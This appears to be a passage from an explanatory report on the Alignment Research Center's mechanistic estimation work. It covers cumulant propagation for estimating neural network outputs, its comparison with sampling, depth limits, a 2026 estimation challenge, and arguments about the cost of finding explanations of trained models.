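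In this example, knowing which bits matter only halves the typical error at 512 checks, which is why the principle is about matching sampling, not beating it by a wide margin. ARC expects much larger gains on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people.

### What holds so far, and a stronger claim that failed

ARC has tested the principle on several mathematical problems whose parameters are random rather than trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (May 2026) includes counting the assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and finding the share of space that lies on the required side of every plane in a random set. For both, the mechanistic methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind sampling for the permanent of a random matrix of zeros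 and ones (a sum over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and column). None of these problems needs an explanation, because the parameters were not selected for anything and there is no hidden structure to point out.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that a mechanistic estimator cannot always do strictly better than sampling, although ARC had hoped it could. Their measure adds up an estimator's squared errors as its budget grows. Sampling's squared error falls as 1/N, so its total is infinite, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. For the total to be finite, the error must fall slightly faster, by about a logarithmic factor. The researchers found estimators with a finite total for random logical formulas and for two problems involving tensors and linear operators, but an internal OpenAI model found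 and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which never required a speed-up over sampling.

### Cumulant propagation

For random networks, ARC's method is cumulant propagation, which tracks a few summary statistics of the activations, called cumulants, from layer to layer. The first-order cumulant of a neuron is its average, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure joint patterns among three or more activations that averages and covariances don't capture. These higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so they also measure how far a distribution is from normal.

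Wu and colleagues apply the method to multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, with normally distributed inputs. The analyst chooses the highest order K to track, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0 and variance 1 and are independent, so all their other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the layer's weight matrix W. Averages μ become Wμ, covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. This step adds no error of its own.
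3. Apply the neurons' non-linear function. This step is approximate. It treats each neuron's input as roughly normal and uses the higher cumulants, up to order K, as corrections.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the average at the output.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand. Let the hidden neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

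Both have average 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Each neuron outputs h = ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a normal z with average 0 and variance 1, the average of h is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the average of h² is 0.5. The variance of h is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341.

With K = 2, the algorithm approximates the covariance of the two outputs by multiplying the input covariance by each neuron's average slope. A ReLU has slope 1 half the time and slope 0 the other half, so the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The exact value is 0.180.

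An added output neuron computes ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Its input has average 0 and, using the algorithm's figures, variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15, or 0.382. If that input were normally distributed, the output would average 0.399 × √0.382, or 0.246. The table compares this estimate with more careful ones.

| Statistics used for the output neuron | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Average and variance, with the covariance shortcut | 0.246 |
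| Average and exact variance | 0.227 |
| Same, with a correction from the fourth-order cumulant | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

Using more statistics improves the estimates, but even the best one is 16% too high, mainly because h₁ − h₂ is far from normally distributed. Both hidden neurons are off 35% of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of activations, and these sums are close to normal by the central limit theorem. Neurons are also much less correlated. A typical covariance in a network of width n is around 1/√n. For 256 neurons that is about 0.06 instead of 0.6, so the covariance shortcut is off by only about 2%. This kind of estimate is therefore easier in wide networks, even though they are harder for a person to read.

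### What each extra order gains

A network of width n has nᴷ cumulants of order K. For a fixed depth, the basic algorithm takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹, and its squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. At width 256, going up one order therefore takes about 256 times the compute and divides the squared error by about 256. Sampling reduces squared error by the same factor for the same increase in compute, and Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm matches sampling up to constant factors.

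They then found a compressed way of storing the highest-order cumulants, which saves a further factor of n from the third order upwards. With this version, the time to reach a squared error of ε² is at most proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, so it is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The depth stays fixed while the width grows without limit.
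- The weights are independent normal numbers with variance 2/n, the inputs are normal too, and the error is an average over many such networks.
- The neurons' non-linear function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, though the researchers expect the proof to extend to other functions.
- The target ε² is no larger than about 1/n², which at width 256 means the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples or more.
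- The target doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The theorem concerns unlimited width, so it guarantees nothing at any particular width. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, using the average of 17 billion samples as the true answer. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. At some budgets they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the gain was about 1,000-fold. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

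The error analysis also shaped the algorithm. Cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are much larger than the rest. The error of a version that ignored this didn't shrink as width increased, so tracking more statistics would not have been enough on its own.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often run slower than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has optimised the code. They also do badly in narrow networks, where raising K can make the estimate worse because the corrections form a series that converges only when the network is wide enough for its depth.

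### Rare events

The advantage over sampling grows when estimating a small probability. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation with K = 3 about as much compute as 5,695 random runs.

For events with a probability of one in 570,000, the typical error of cumulant propagation's estimate was under 30% of the probability. Random sampling would need over six million runs for that accuracy. With 5,695 runs, it would almost always produce no events, and a single event would give an estimate about 100 times the true probability. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative for probabilities down to about one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

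One alternative used sampling to measure the average and variance of the last neuron's input, then assumed a normal distribution. It did worse, mostly because it ignored the third-order cumulant, which captures asymmetry. A slight asymmetry hardly affects the average output but has a large effect far out in the tail, so the extra detail in the explanation matters much more for rare events.

ARC is interested in rare events because ordinary training may never include a dangerous but very unlikely input. Training against a mechanistic estimate could penalise the danger before it occurs. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimising a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the guarantees cover only random weights and the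 weights stop being random as soon as training starts.

### Depth

The error of cumulant propagation grows with the number of layers, unlike sampling's, because each layer's approximations feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Their measurements roughly fit this when L is large. With K = 3, making a network eight times as deep would multiply the squared error by about 512. At width 256 and eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

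To find a better method, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026. Entrants wrote programs that receive the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average outputs within a fixed compute budget. Any method was allowed, including sampling. In ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

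| Round | Width | Layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In both main phases, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. This assessment came before the final re-evaluation of the entries on new networks, but it is the clearest official evidence that ARC's expectation did not hold at depth 32. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance. By the (L/n)ᴷ rule, this change would cut the squared error 512-fold at K = 3.

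Entrants' reports differ on which methods beat sampling. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, built a method that never runs the network. It propagates statistics through the layers and corrects them with learned adjustments. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same amount of arithmetic had about a quarter of the method's squared error. When Pepper supplied the true averages and covariances at every layer, a related version of the method beat quasi-Monte Carlo by a factor of 4.7. The formulas for a single layer were therefore good enough, but the statistics used in them had become too inaccurate by the later layers. Tracking the full set of third-order cumulants would have required between 1.4 and 3.4 times the entire compute budget. Pepper's substitute needed less computation but captured only about half of the cumulants' variance.

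*Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026) describes a hybrid program that scored twice as well as the contest's sampling baseline. The program runs the network on a few thousand random inputs and also computes the average activations at layer 6 from the weights, a depth where the computed averages are still accurate. If the sampled activations at that layer are higher on average than the computed ones, the final outputs are probably off in a related way, so the program corrects for it. The write-up also reports that ARC's own algorithm with K = 3 had a squared error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ at depth 4 and 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ at depth 32, almost 300 times as large.

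A third entrant did better still, beating the baseline by a factor of 4.2, without using the weights to choose anything. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same set of inputs, spaced to cover the input space more evenly than random ones. The method involves no understanding of the particular network.

These reports may not represent the submissions as a whole. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who counted 864 graded submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. ARC also offered separate prizes for algorithmic ideas and favoured mechanistic methods in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. This gave entrants a reason to write up methods that didn't have the best scores.

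The depth problem doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because a different mechanistic algorithm might avoid it. Wu and colleagues believe there is one whose error doesn't grow with depth. But even for random networks, they list matching sampling at large depth as an open problem, along with matching it for narrow networks at very high precision. So the principle remains unproven in the setting where ARC has made the most progress.

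### Why training makes it harder

In a wide random network, higher-order cumulants are small enough to drop, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose three activations each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and training has made their product always +1. Any two of them are independent, so their averages and covariances are the same as those of three unrelated activations. The pattern appears only in the third-order cumulant, which an estimator with K = 2 leaves out, so it would put the probability that all three are +1 at one in eight instead of the correct one in four.

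Raising K to 3 catches this case, but a network could tie ten activations together in the same way, and the dependence would not appear in any cumulant below order ten. At width 256 there are about 10²⁴ cumulants of order ten, so the estimator can't track them all and needs the explanation π to identify which ones matter. For random networks π could be empty.

ARC compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured way of generating random weights, under which the trained weights would look typical. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by applying a function to its own weights that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The structure that matters might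 then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

The closest ARC has come to handling a trained network is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The explanation stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and the estimator computes the output's cumulants from them. As of November 2025, this worked by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but ARC still needed an efficient way to add up the terms for less extreme widths.

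Trained networks also receive text or images, not normally distributed numbers. ARC proposes to learn the distribution of inputs from examples while still deducing the network's response from its weights. It reasons that the data hasn't been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimised the network to look good. ARC has done little work on this part.

### What it should cost to find an explanation

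The matching sampling principle is only a claim that a suitable explanation exists. It would be little help if finding one took a million times as long as training the network. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, argued in 2022 that finding one should take a modest amount of computation. His argument, in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, assumes that researchers have a formal definition of an explanation and a quick way to check one, so that finding an explanation becomes a search problem, much like training.

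Suppose a model with 175 billion parameters has an explanation that also fits into 175 billion parameters. If training were a blind search through all possible models, a blind search for the explanation would take no longer. Real training improves a model in small steps, so the argument holds only if, at each step, a good explanation of the current model can be updated with a change no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thought this was plausible for gradient descent, the usual training method, but had not shown it.

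However, an explanation can be larger than what it explains. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, which take perhaps 200 bits to write down. The reason two patterns tend to appear together might involve an arrangement of 250 cells. A search limited to explanations as short as the rules would miss it.

Christiano's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. If gliders cause a noticeable correlation, they must arise fairly often when the grid starts from random cells. An analyst who spends as much compute searching random cells as the model spends simulating them will therefore find gliders, or any other pattern common enough to cause the correlation. Christiano conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more compute than finding the model and running it. In 2022 ARC had neither a strong argument that this holds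 in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

ARC later used the idea in a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights. An explaining algorithm receives the same seed, so it can follow every step of training, and produces π in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two take equally long, explaining the model doubles the total time, which ARC considers a small increase if it avoids a catastrophe.

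### Hidden programs and the missing example

Following the training run may be essential. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. In principle, someone could scramble a neural network's weights in this way, and every method that starts from the finished weights would then fail, however much effort went into it. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) gives this as the reason to record structure while training creates it.

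The argument concerns the worst case. Nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles anything, and researchers have found readable structure in the finished weights of many small networks. But the argument does rule out a general guarantee for methods that use only the weights, as anyone studying a model released by another company must. It does not refute Christiano's conjecture, because the conjecture allows the explainer as much compute as it took to find the model, and the process that produced a scrambled program had access to the plain one.

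Access to the training run doesn't guarantee an explanation, though. A training step changes billions of weights at once, and ARC has no general method for recognising which changes add structure, or for writing that structure down in a form an estimator can use. The June post says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. AlgZoo's 432-parameter network is one candidate, but attempts to analyse it have not succeeded so far. According to the post, good examples in simple models would be a major success, and continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".
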